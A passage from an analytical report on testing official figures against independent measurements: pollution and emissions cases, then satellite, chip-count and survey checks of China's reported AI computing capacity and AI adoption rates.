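(The study measures changes in logarithms, so the largest fall, 51 per cent, is nearer 40 per cent in ordinary terms.)

In the less strict regions, the plants' reports and the satellite data agree reasonably well. In the key regions, the plants reported a larger cut, but the satellite data show almost none. The isolated plants made up about the same share of local capacity in both groups of regions, so neighbouring power plants do not explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that plants falsified their data where the new limit was hardest to meet.

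I think this evidence is weaker than the evidence on PM10. Few plants were isolated enough to use, and splitting them by region leaves even fewer. Just after the deadline, only about half of the hourly readings reported by plants in the key regions met the new limit. A firm inventing data might be expected to report better compliance, although it may have thought a large but incomplete improvement was more believable. Chimney monitors also measure concentration, so a plant that cleaned its gas but ran for longer could lower its readings without cutting its total emissions much.

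### American counties and the monitoring calendar

Officials in democracies also respond to how they are measured. Under the US Clean Air Act, a county that breaches the limits on particles faces costly emission controls and can lose approval for highway projects. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, roughly twice as much as monitoring every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the dates in advance.

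In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure the air around monitoring sites that ran on a six-day cycle, including on days when the monitors were off. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county had recently come close to the pollution limit and almost zero when its air had been good. It disappeared after a monitor was retired, and there was no gap around sites that measured every day. Weekday traffic cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week.

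Local governments seem to have contributed to the cleaner air on days when the monitors were on. Cities were 10 per cent more likely on those days to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and avoid other polluting activities. Unlike the Chinese readings, the American ones were accurate, but they were a poor sample of the year.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined more recent data, from 2014 to 2020. Particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days at sites that measured every third day, and about 4 per cent higher at daily sites when they were offline. The result was inconclusive for sites that measured every sixth day, the schedule Zou had studied.

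The watchdog also tested sites individually and found that 151 of the 423 that measured intermittently (36 per cent) had significantly worse air when they were not measuring. Among 609 sites that measured daily, the share was 3.6 per cent, about what chance would produce at the usual significance levels. If the inspectors had counted the unmonitored pollution, 18 per cent of the sites with worse offline air would have failed the standard instead of meeting it.

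The inspectors found no malicious behaviour at any particular site. Predictable monitoring dates let factories time their emissions, and a site that monitors daily can go offline because a part breaks or because someone shuts it down when they expect high pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests for deliberate shutdowns by checking whether they coincide with times when a county expects its air to deteriorate. The EPA agreed to restrict circulation of the monitoring schedule and to screen sites regularly against other measurements.

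### China's missing billion tonnes of carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is harder to check from the air than soot. It stays there for a very long time, and plants and soils absorb and release huge amounts of it, so one country's emissions are difficult to pick out. Governments therefore calculate most of their emissions from fuel statistics:

> emissions = tonnes of fuel burned × carbon per tonne × share of the carbon that burns

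An error in the coal statistics causes an error in the emissions figure. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) applied this formula to China's two official sets of energy data. The national data gave 7.69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2010, and the provincial data added up to 9.08 billion. The gap of 1.4 billion tonnes was about equal to Japan's annual emissions. In 1997 the two totals had differed by about 1 per cent.

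Coal accounted for 71 per cent of the gap. China's statistics bureau explained that provinces used different factors to convert fuels into a standard energy unit. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the physical tonnages also differed. The provinces reported 3.91 billion tonnes of raw coal and the national accounts 3.16 billion.

Guan and colleagues suggested that the provincial figures could be too high and the national figure too low. Provinces had an incentive to report enough energy use to support their inflated GDP, while a national target to cut energy use per unit of output by 20 per cent encouraged the central government to under-report. Many small mines and coal-washing plants also kept no proper records, and some that the government had ordered to close had quietly reopened.

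The bureau later brought its figures closer to those of the provinces. In 2015, after an economic census had found gaps in the data from small firms, it raised its estimate of coal use in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17 per cent. The gaps suggest that much of the revision corrected ordinary error rather than deliberate understatement. The bureau published the revision itself, though with little publicity.

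More coal does not necessarily mean more carbon dioxide. A later team led by Guan measured the quality of the coal China burns, much of which is low, and concluded that the country's emissions might be lower than earlier estimates, according to ENN's *China's carbon emissions may be lower than estimated*. If a country burns 17 per cent more coal than its statistics show, but each tonne contains 15 per cent less carbon than the standard assumption, its emissions are almost unchanged. An outsider who corrected only the tonnage would wrongly conclude that the country was hiding emissions.

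### Methane leaks that nobody declared

Methane is easier to detect because a large leak forms a concentrated plume. The gas absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, so a satellite can compare the sunlight reflected from the ground inside and outside the plume to work out how much methane the plume contains. Combining that amount with the wind speed gives an estimate of the leak rate in tonnes per hour.

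In June 2023 a gas well in south-western Kazakhstan blew out and caught fire, and it leaked until December. Scientists who analysed satellite images estimated that it released about 127,000 tonnes of methane, one of the largest recorded leaks from a single well. The operator denied that a substantial amount had escaped and suggested that the satellites had picked up water vapour. That explanation is unlikely because several satellites recorded the plume over several months.

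The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that methane emissions from the energy sector were about 70 per cent higher than governments had reported. Many governments had multiplied the number of wells or the tonnes of coal by a standard leak rate, and some had not updated their figures for years, so the gap is poor evidence of deliberate concealment. Satellites miss many leaks because they need clear skies and sunlight, perform badly over open water, and often can't detect small leaks. A satellite image without a plume is therefore much weaker evidence for a low official figure than a plume is against it.

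### CFC-11: from an atmospheric anomaly to factories in China

Factories once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, all countries agreed to end its production by 2010. Governments then reported production close to zero.

CFC-11 has almost no natural source, and sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2 per cent of it each year. Scientists can therefore calculate the world's emissions from a few remote monitoring stations:

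> emissions = amount destroyed in the year − fall in the amount in the atmosphere

In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of a gas and loses 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes. Some emissions are expected because old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks for decades, but they should decline slowly.

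In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had fallen about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which indicated that the new source was in the north. Air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

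Locating the source required stations closer to it. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are sometimes downwind of China. They ran weather models backwards to trace where the air in each spike of CFC-11 had come from. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The two stations receive little air from western China or most other countries, so the researchers could not tell where the rest came from.

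In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. China increased its inspections. Studies published in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the rise. The fall also supports the conclusion that the emissions came from new production, because leaks from old foam would not have stopped so suddenly.

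The measurements do not show whether Beijing knew about the illegal production when it reported almost none. Its report could have been accurate for every registered factory. Outsiders discovered the omission because they measured the total in the atmosphere, which includes emissions from unregistered factories.

### Which AI figures an instrument could check

Instrument checks gave the clearest results where physics tied the activity closely to the signal. Any unexpected CFC-11 in the air must have come from a factory or old foam, whereas carbon dioxide could have come from a forest. Among AI figures, only those on computing capacity have a similar link, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. That link is looser than for CFC-11, because new chips do far more computing than old ones with the same power.

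The Chinese pollution figures also suggest how a government could make its own AI figures more believable. Reported PM10 changed when readings began going straight to the central government instead of through the officials who were evaluated on them. Automatic reporting by power plants achieved less, at least where the limits were tightest, probably because the plants still maintained the monitors. A live feed of electricity use or computing hours from every data centre would have the same weakness if the operators, or a local government competing to become an AI hub, could adjust the meters.

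## Checking reported AI computing capacity from satellites and chip counts

A small number of companies make nearly all AI chips, and buildings that hold many of these chips need cooling equipment big enough to photograph from space. Researchers have estimated China's computing capacity from satellite images of the buildings and from counts of the chips. To compare either estimate with the official total, they need to express the two in the same unit.

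### The official series and its number format

Three Chinese agencies have published totals for AI computing capacity. The industry ministry reported 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That implies about 789 EFLOPS in mid-2025. The National Data Administration reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. The planning agency, the NDRC, put capacity above 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

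The July figure fits badly with the others. Capacity grew by about 99 EFLOPS a month in the first half of 2026, but the NDRC's figure implies growth of at least 265 EFLOPS in July alone. Several large centres may have opened that month, but the two agencies more likely count different facilities. The 177 per cent rise is safer to use because its starting and ending figures come from the same ministry.

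None of these totals is given with a number format. Chinese industry reports usually quote AI computing at 16-bit, but China has used 32-bit for at least one national target. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, notes that the "East Data, West Computing" project, which shifts data processing to the energy-rich west, aimed for 300 EFLOPS at 32-bit in 2025.

Analysts convert such totals into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them:

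> H100e = total operations per second ÷ operations per second of one H100 in the same format

An H100 performs about 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many 16-bit operations, and only about 0.07 quadrillion operations in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

| Official figure | EFLOPS | Million H100e if 8-bit | If 16-bit | If 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 789 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11.8 |
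| December 2025 | 1,590 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 23.7 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 32.6 |
| July 2026 | over 2,450 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 36.6 |

The reported capacity cannot be a 32-bit figure. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate that the leading chip designers had supplied the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips to the entire world. The reported figure could be 8-bit, but it is more likely 16-bit.

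Outside analysts usually calculate H100 equivalents (H100e) from 8-bit performance, but using 16-bit performance instead makes little difference for the main Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 384 of these chips deliver 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit, so each is worth about 0.79 of an H100. The 8-bit estimate is 0.76.

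### How Epoch AI gets from cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, describes in its *Methodology* how it estimates the capacity of individual data centres. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and existing databases, and sometimes by searching satellite images of a district where they expect one. They look for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which in China often has its own building. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

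Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI uses the fans' number and size to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates the power available to the computing equipment, known as IT power:

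> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

The last steps convert power into chips and chips into computing power:

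> number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
>
> computing power = number of chips × operations per second per chip

The overheads cover the other equipment that AI chips need, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. In a recent Nvidia system, they bring the total power use per chip to about 1.74 times the chip's own. A 100 MW site with 1-kilowatt Nvidia B200 chips would therefore hold about 57,000 of them, or about 144,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. With the mix of Huawei chips that Epoch AI assumes for one Chinese site, the same 100 MW would provide only about 48,000 H100e.

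Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from estimates of who bought which chips and when. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the type and number of chips are difficult to determine from images, and the threefold difference in this example supports their argument.

The power estimate is more reliable. Cooling equipment of a given size can in principle remove twice or half as much heat as the model predicts, but where Epoch AI had another estimate of IT power to compare with, the model's result was 77 to 118 per cent of it. The researchers had tuned the model on those same cases, so it will probably do worse on new ones. They estimate that 80 per cent of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors come from misidentifying equipment. The model once gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts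 for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

For American sites, researchers can often correct such mistakes with documents. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, they had six sources for the power of each building, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Few comparable documents may be public in an opaque state.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. Most of the sites are in the United States. The method misses many data centres below 100 MW and some larger ones without visible fans. The sum of the known sites is therefore a minimum for a country, and a higher national total is not suspicious in itself. Federal Reserve staff (2026) likewise treat the data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

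Satellite images are better at exposing false claims about a particular site. The Federation of American Scientists found that company announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, did not always match what was visible on the ground.

### Huawei's Horinger site, image by image

Epoch AI has applied the method to a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates each stage of construction.

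| Date | What was visible | Estimated computing power in operation (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in the West, South and North zones | 0 |
| February 2025 | Building 1 complete, Building 4 missing several cooling towers, shells of Buildings 2 and 5 under construction | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans turning on Building 1 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, but a crane and no vapour at Building 4 | 19,000 |
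| May 2026 | Fans turning on Building 4, cars parked outside | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning on Building 5, Building 6 under construction | 81,000 |

A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghost images. These show that something inside needs cooling, but not how heavily the chips are used. The North zone has nearly identical three-storey buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so Epoch AI left it out of the AI total.

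*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses a cooling model to estimate 286 MW for the four finished buildings in the West and South zones. Three of them were operating by August, with an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these chips have about as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

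The estimate relies partly on Chinese reporting as well as satellite images. Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, which reduced the total for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW. Outsiders cannot audit that percentage, and a zone that wants to attract AI companies benefits from reporting a high one. The August estimate would fall to about 53,000 H100e if the true rate were 50 per cent and rise to about 107,000 if every rack were full. False reporting could not push the estimate above that higher figure, which is set by the cooling equipment.

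The value of 0.76 H100e for a 910C also comes from Huawei's own disclosures. Epoch AI's projections depend even more on Chinese reports. Epoch AI expects Building 2 to open in December 2026 because a local government announced that it had filed completion papers in September. For Building 6, due in 2028, it relies on a report that the building can hold 100,000 AI chips.

Horinger's 81,000 H100e equal about 80 EFLOPS at 16-bit, or less than 4 per cent of the official total for June. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Three sites of that size would provide about 11 per cent of the total. TechNode reports that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. To supply the rest, the other 49 would need to average about 40,000 H100e, half of Horinger's capacity. That is possible, but satellite researchers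 have identified far too few sites to confirm it.

### Counting the chips supplied

Chip counts can cover a whole country without locating any data centers. Aqib Zakaria's supply-side estimate for ChinaTalk adds up the computing power that Chinese companies obtain through every route.

| Source | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
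| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal purchases are the most certain part of the count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings reveal much about their sales to China. Huawei's chips account for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power. ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear whether Chinese chips perform as well as specified. The count also includes chips that have since burnt out.

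H100 equivalents (H100e) are a crude measure of a chip's usefulness. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. Each counts as only 0.15 H100e, but according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because of its fast memory.

The largest category, chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, is also the least certain. The American cloud providers that ChinaTalk asked would not reveal how much of their computing serves Chinese customers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a similar estimate of about 1 million H100e for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These chips are not in China, so an official total of the country's facilities should not include them. Without them, ChinaTalk's count is about 1.8 million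 H100e.

### Counting the work the chips do

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much computing power China's AI services need. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously. For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for one model, raised the figure by half because labs may under-report, and extrapolated to other companies. The calculation then goes:

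> running models: 237,000 ÷ 55% utilisation = 431,000 H100e
>
> training: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 working hours per chip = 128,000 H100e
>
> total stock: about 558,000 ÷ 20% utilisation of the whole fleet = 2.8 million H100e

The figure of 2,336 hours is based on the assumption that training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation. The final 20 per cent allows for chips that are in transit, in reserve or in newly built centres.

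The two ChinaTalk writers did not share their results until both had finished, and the newsletter suggests that the agreement may mean they are on the right track. But Corvino's result depends largely on the last step, which divides by the share of the fleet in use. Corvino uses 20 per cent but considers 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives a range from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million H100e. The 20 per cent comes from conversations and the range other analysts commonly propose, and nobody can measure the share in use without knowing how big the fleet is. If Chinese companies had bought twice as many chips and left the extra ones unused, the workloads would be the same and so would Corvino's estimate.

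The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 per cent as the share of all purchased chips doing anything at a given moment. By its own figures, about 237,000 H100e are running models at any moment and training uses another 34,000 on average. If those 271,000 are 20 per cent of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. A fleet of 2.8 million would mean that only about 10 per cent of the chips were working. The match with the chip count is therefore very weak evidence that either estimate is right.

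### Chips that official records may miss

Smuggled chips are the largest source of uncertainty in counts of AI chips in China. Their owners have reason to hide them from foreign governments and may not declare them to Chinese statisticians either.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled computing capacity in two ways. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, about half of them in a single American case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. Drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumes that such cases reveal about a quarter of the total, but allows for 10 to 80 per cent. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each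 sells, and gives a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Trade statistics offer another check because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In this case, the opaque state's own customs records include goods that are missing from the other country's.

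Some of these gaps result from definitions. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain this in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article from December, and point to prices instead. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

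Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74, that would be about 1.2 million H100 equivalents if the chips were all H100s and 2.2 million if they were all B200s, or somewhat less if the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure appears to include shipments in 2026. It is also harder to check because it is partly based on private sources.

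### The official total against the counts

The official total for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100e if it is in 16-bit format. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million inside China. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a total of about 2 million, since it describes its 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises newer research based on customs records, which finds that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there. A tenth of ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million is also about 2 million. China's share of the number of chips is higher, about 18 per cent according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, because many of its chips are less powerful.

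These three outside estimates share sources, so they do not independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk took most of its sales figures from Epoch AI's chip-sales dataset, described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* by You, Somala and Edelman. The two smuggling estimates build on the same study by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. An error in the estimate of Huawei's sales would affect all of them.

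Even so, the official stock looks plausible. It is about 12 per cent below ChinaTalk's central count and within the range of about 1.2 to 3 million H100e given by adding up the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's categories. If the official figure were in 8-bit format, it would equal only 0.8 million H100e, which is below that range. Officials are therefore unlikely to have claimed several times the real capacity.

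The official figure could still contain a smaller exaggeration. ChinaTalk's count is about 1.36 million H100e without smuggled chips. If official statisticians leave smuggled chips out, officials could have inflated everything else by 18 per cent and still published 1.6 million. The two errors would cancel out, so the totals would still match.

The figure for June 2026 is harder to assess because the counts mostly stop at the end of 2025. At 16-bit, official capacity rose by about 0.6 million H100e in the first half of 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade that year. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, $11 billion would also buy about 0.6 million. If official statistics miss these servers, the true stock is now further above the reported one.

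Officials may have more reason to exaggerate later, because export controls could make it hard to reach the industry ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, about 4.5 times the June total.

### What the 71.4 per cent utilisation rate measures

The industry ministry also said that computing facilities nationwide had an "overall utilization rate" of 71.4 per cent in June 2026, according to Xinhua. ChinaTalk's figure of 10 to 30 per cent seems to contradict this. ServerNews also describes data centres built under "East Data, West Computing" as idle and struggling to sell their capacity.

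Xinhua did not define the 71.4 per cent rate. It is probably the share of racks with equipment installed rather than the share of chips in use, since Chinese data-centre statistics customarily report rack occupancy and the figure is close to the 76 per cent occupancy at Horinger. If 71.4 per cent of racks are occupied and their chips run 28 per cent of the time, about 20 per cent of total capacity is in use. On that reading, the official rate and ChinaTalk's estimate are compatible.

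The rate may also be a poor guide to AI use because it covers all computing facilities. Global Times reports that China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, or about 34 gigawatts at the 2.5 kilowatts per rack used in Chinese statistics. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so the official 1.6 million H100e would need about 3.4 gigawatts, a tenth of the total. If AI racks were only 20 per cent full and all other racks 77 per cent full, the average would still be about 71 per cent.

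Reports of idle data centres can be true even when new chips are scarce. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes a shortage of Huawei chips in China. Customers may be competing for the newest chips while few want older ones or data centres far from their users.

Chinese officials acknowledge that computing power needs to be better used. In China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, lists better utilisation among the next steps, and He Baohong of a state research academy says policy attention has moved from building facilities to whether businesses can use them. The ministry has also announced nationwide monitoring of computing power. If its system records how busy the chips are, the ministry could publish a utilisation rate that outsiders could compare with ChinaTalk's.

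At 10 per cent utilisation, the 2.2 million H100e reported for June would do as much work as 220,000 running constantly, rising to 660,000 at 30 per cent. This threefold difference matters to anyone using the capacity figure to judge how much AI work China can do, and is about as wide as ChinaTalk's whole range for the number of chips inside China.

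## Checking reported AI adoption rates

Chip counts give a rough upper limit on how much AI work a country can do, but they show little about who does it. To check an adoption claim, an outsider has to compare it with other official figures, ask people, or use the records of the companies that run the software.

### The Chinese figures side by side

Several Chinese state bodies published industrial AI adoption rates in the second half of 2026. The highest is the NDRC's figure of over 80 per cent for "key industries", which Xinhua repeated on 1 December. On 19 October Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics, said that the penetration rate of AI in "key scenarios" at larger manufacturers had passed one third, according to 第一财经's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026). Ma and Wang report that a month earlier a state research centre for industrial information security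 had put the rate at 34.2 per cent and said that 10.6 per cent of larger manufacturers used large AI models, the kind behind chatbots. In early December Wei Wei, a department head at the industry ministry, said that over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

*第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the regular report of the state-run China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), includes another figure, from the market research firm IDC.

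| Figure | Who produced it | Period or date | Population | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | NDRC | July and December 2026 | "Key industries", not listed | "Penetration", not defined |
| Over one third | National Bureau of Statistics | October 2026 | Manufacturers above designated size | AI in "key scenarios", not listed |
| 34.2% | State research centre | First half of 2026 | Manufacturing | AI in "key scenarios", not listed |
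| 10.6% | State research centre | First half of 2026 | Manufacturers above designated size | Large models that support changes to the business |
| Over 30% | Industry ministry | December 2026 | Manufacturers above designated size | "Adoption" of AI, not defined |
| 47.5% | IDC | 2025 | Industrial firms | Large models and agents |

The statistics bureau and the research centre use the same term and almost the same number, so the bureau probably repeated the centre's figure instead of measuring AI use itself. If so, the bureau's "over one third" does not confirm the centre's 34.2 per cent.

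A penetration rate in key scenarios could mean either the share of firms that use AI in at least one important task, such as quality inspection, or the average share of such tasks in which firms use AI. If three of ten factories each use AI in one of ten important tasks and the other seven do not use it, the first measure is 30 per cent and the second is 3 per cent.

The 34.2 per cent is probably a share of firms rather than a share of scenarios. Jiangsu's target is for its more advanced factories to use AI in over 20 per cent of scenarios by 2027, which would be below average if the average Chinese manufacturer had already reached 34 per cent in mid-2026. The figure could still be a share of scenarios if "key scenarios" is a much shorter list than Jiangsu's. If it is a share of firms, it measures nearly the same thing as the ministry's "over 30 per cent", and three of the official figures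 could be versions of the same number.

CGTN gave the ministry's figure as more than 30 per cent for the end of 2025, and 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026) gave it as over 30 per cent for June 2026. "Over 30" stays true while the rate climbs, so it can't show whether AI use grew. The research centre's rate rose 5.5 points, from 28.7 per cent the year before to 34.2 per cent. If the 28.7 per cent is for mid-2025, it is consistent with the ministry's figure for the end of that year. If it is for the end of 2025, the two bodies disagree or count different things.

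The gap between 34.2 and 10.6 per cent almost certainly comes from different definitions. A camera system that spots scratched parts is AI but usually does not use a large model.

IDC's 47.5 per cent is harder to explain, because it is more than four times the research centre's later figure for large models. IDC's population probably includes mines and power companies, and its definition includes agents as well as large models, but most agents run on large models, so these differences shouldn't matter much. IDC may have surveyed bigger companies or counted trials. It also reported only 9.6 per cent for 2024, which would mean a fivefold rise in a year. The higher figure comes from a private firm, but CNNIC took it from the NDRC's website, so the planning agency was circulating a number far above the one a state research centre later published.

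Nobody outside the government can resolve the gap between the NDRC's 80 per cent and the manufacturing figures, because several explanations fit the same press release. The NDRC may count an industry as penetrated once some of its firms use AI, weight firms by output, or include banks and telecoms operators. It may also count ordinary digital tools. The research centre reports that 86.3 per cent of firms had digitalised their research and design, 81.4 per cent their management and 69.5 per cent their production, so a definition that included that software could easily produce a figure near 80. Officials may also have inflated the number.

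### Why Chinese statisticians lack an agreed measure

The Chinese statisticians Zhu, Geng and He write openly in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* that no definition of AI is universally recognized in China or abroad. Geng works at the statistics bureau's research institute. The paper separates the core AI industry, which makes products such as chips, models and robots, from the use of AI in the rest of the economy. It proposes measuring the core industry first and adding AI use "when conditions mature". Its data run to the end of 2024. Less than two years later, the bureau's spokesman was quoting an adoption rate. It is unclear whether conditions had matured or the bureau had taken the figure from another source.

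Even the core AI industry is hard to define. For firms outside the obvious industry codes, Zhu and colleagues search descriptions of each firm's main business for 110 keywords, then ask government departments to confirm the matches. The keywords include "deep learning" and "facial recognition", but also "database", "blockchain" and "wearable products", so a company that sells fitness watches could match. This is a reasonable way to find AI producers if the departments check carefully. If a ministry used similar words to count AI users without that check, it would include nearly every firm with an IT department, because those firms use databases.

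Definitions can also change between state publications. CNNIC reports that AI had spread to over 70 per cent of business scenarios in flagship factories. CGTN attributes the same 70 per cent to "industrial intelligent agents". This is a much stronger claim, since agents are only one kind of AI. An outsider who read only CGTN would overestimate how far agents had spread, though probably nobody intended this.

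Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that adoption rates for firms vary so much partly because one firm can have many very different AI applications. Castellacci proposes studying individual applications instead, and uses the US government's inventory of its own AI systems, which has 3,611 entries. An inventory would also be easier to audit than a percentage, because an outsider could pick fifty entries at random and check whether each system exists and is used.

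### Smart factories: new plants or new certificates

China's count of smart factories looks like a list of this kind, and it has grown very quickly. The scheme began in 2024 and has basic, advanced and excellence levels below its flagship factories. Xinhua gave the first totals in February 2025, and China Daily (2025) reported the ministry's totals that November. The statistics bureau gave newer totals on 19 October 2026, and according to China Daily, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC gave another on 3 November.

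| Date | Basic | Advanced | Excellence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | over 30,000 | 1,200 | 230 |
| November 2025 | | over 7,000 | over 500 |
| 19 October 2026 | over 56,000 | over 9,000 | over 500 |
| 3 November 2026 | | over 10,000 | |

The number of advanced factories rose by about 5,800 in the nine months to November 2025, or over 600 a month, and by roughly 2,000 over the next eleven months, or about 180 a month. Companies can't have built 5,800 advanced plants from nothing in nine months. The fast start and later slowdown suggest that officials were working through a backlog of plants that already qualified, so most of the increase probably came from certifying existing plants.

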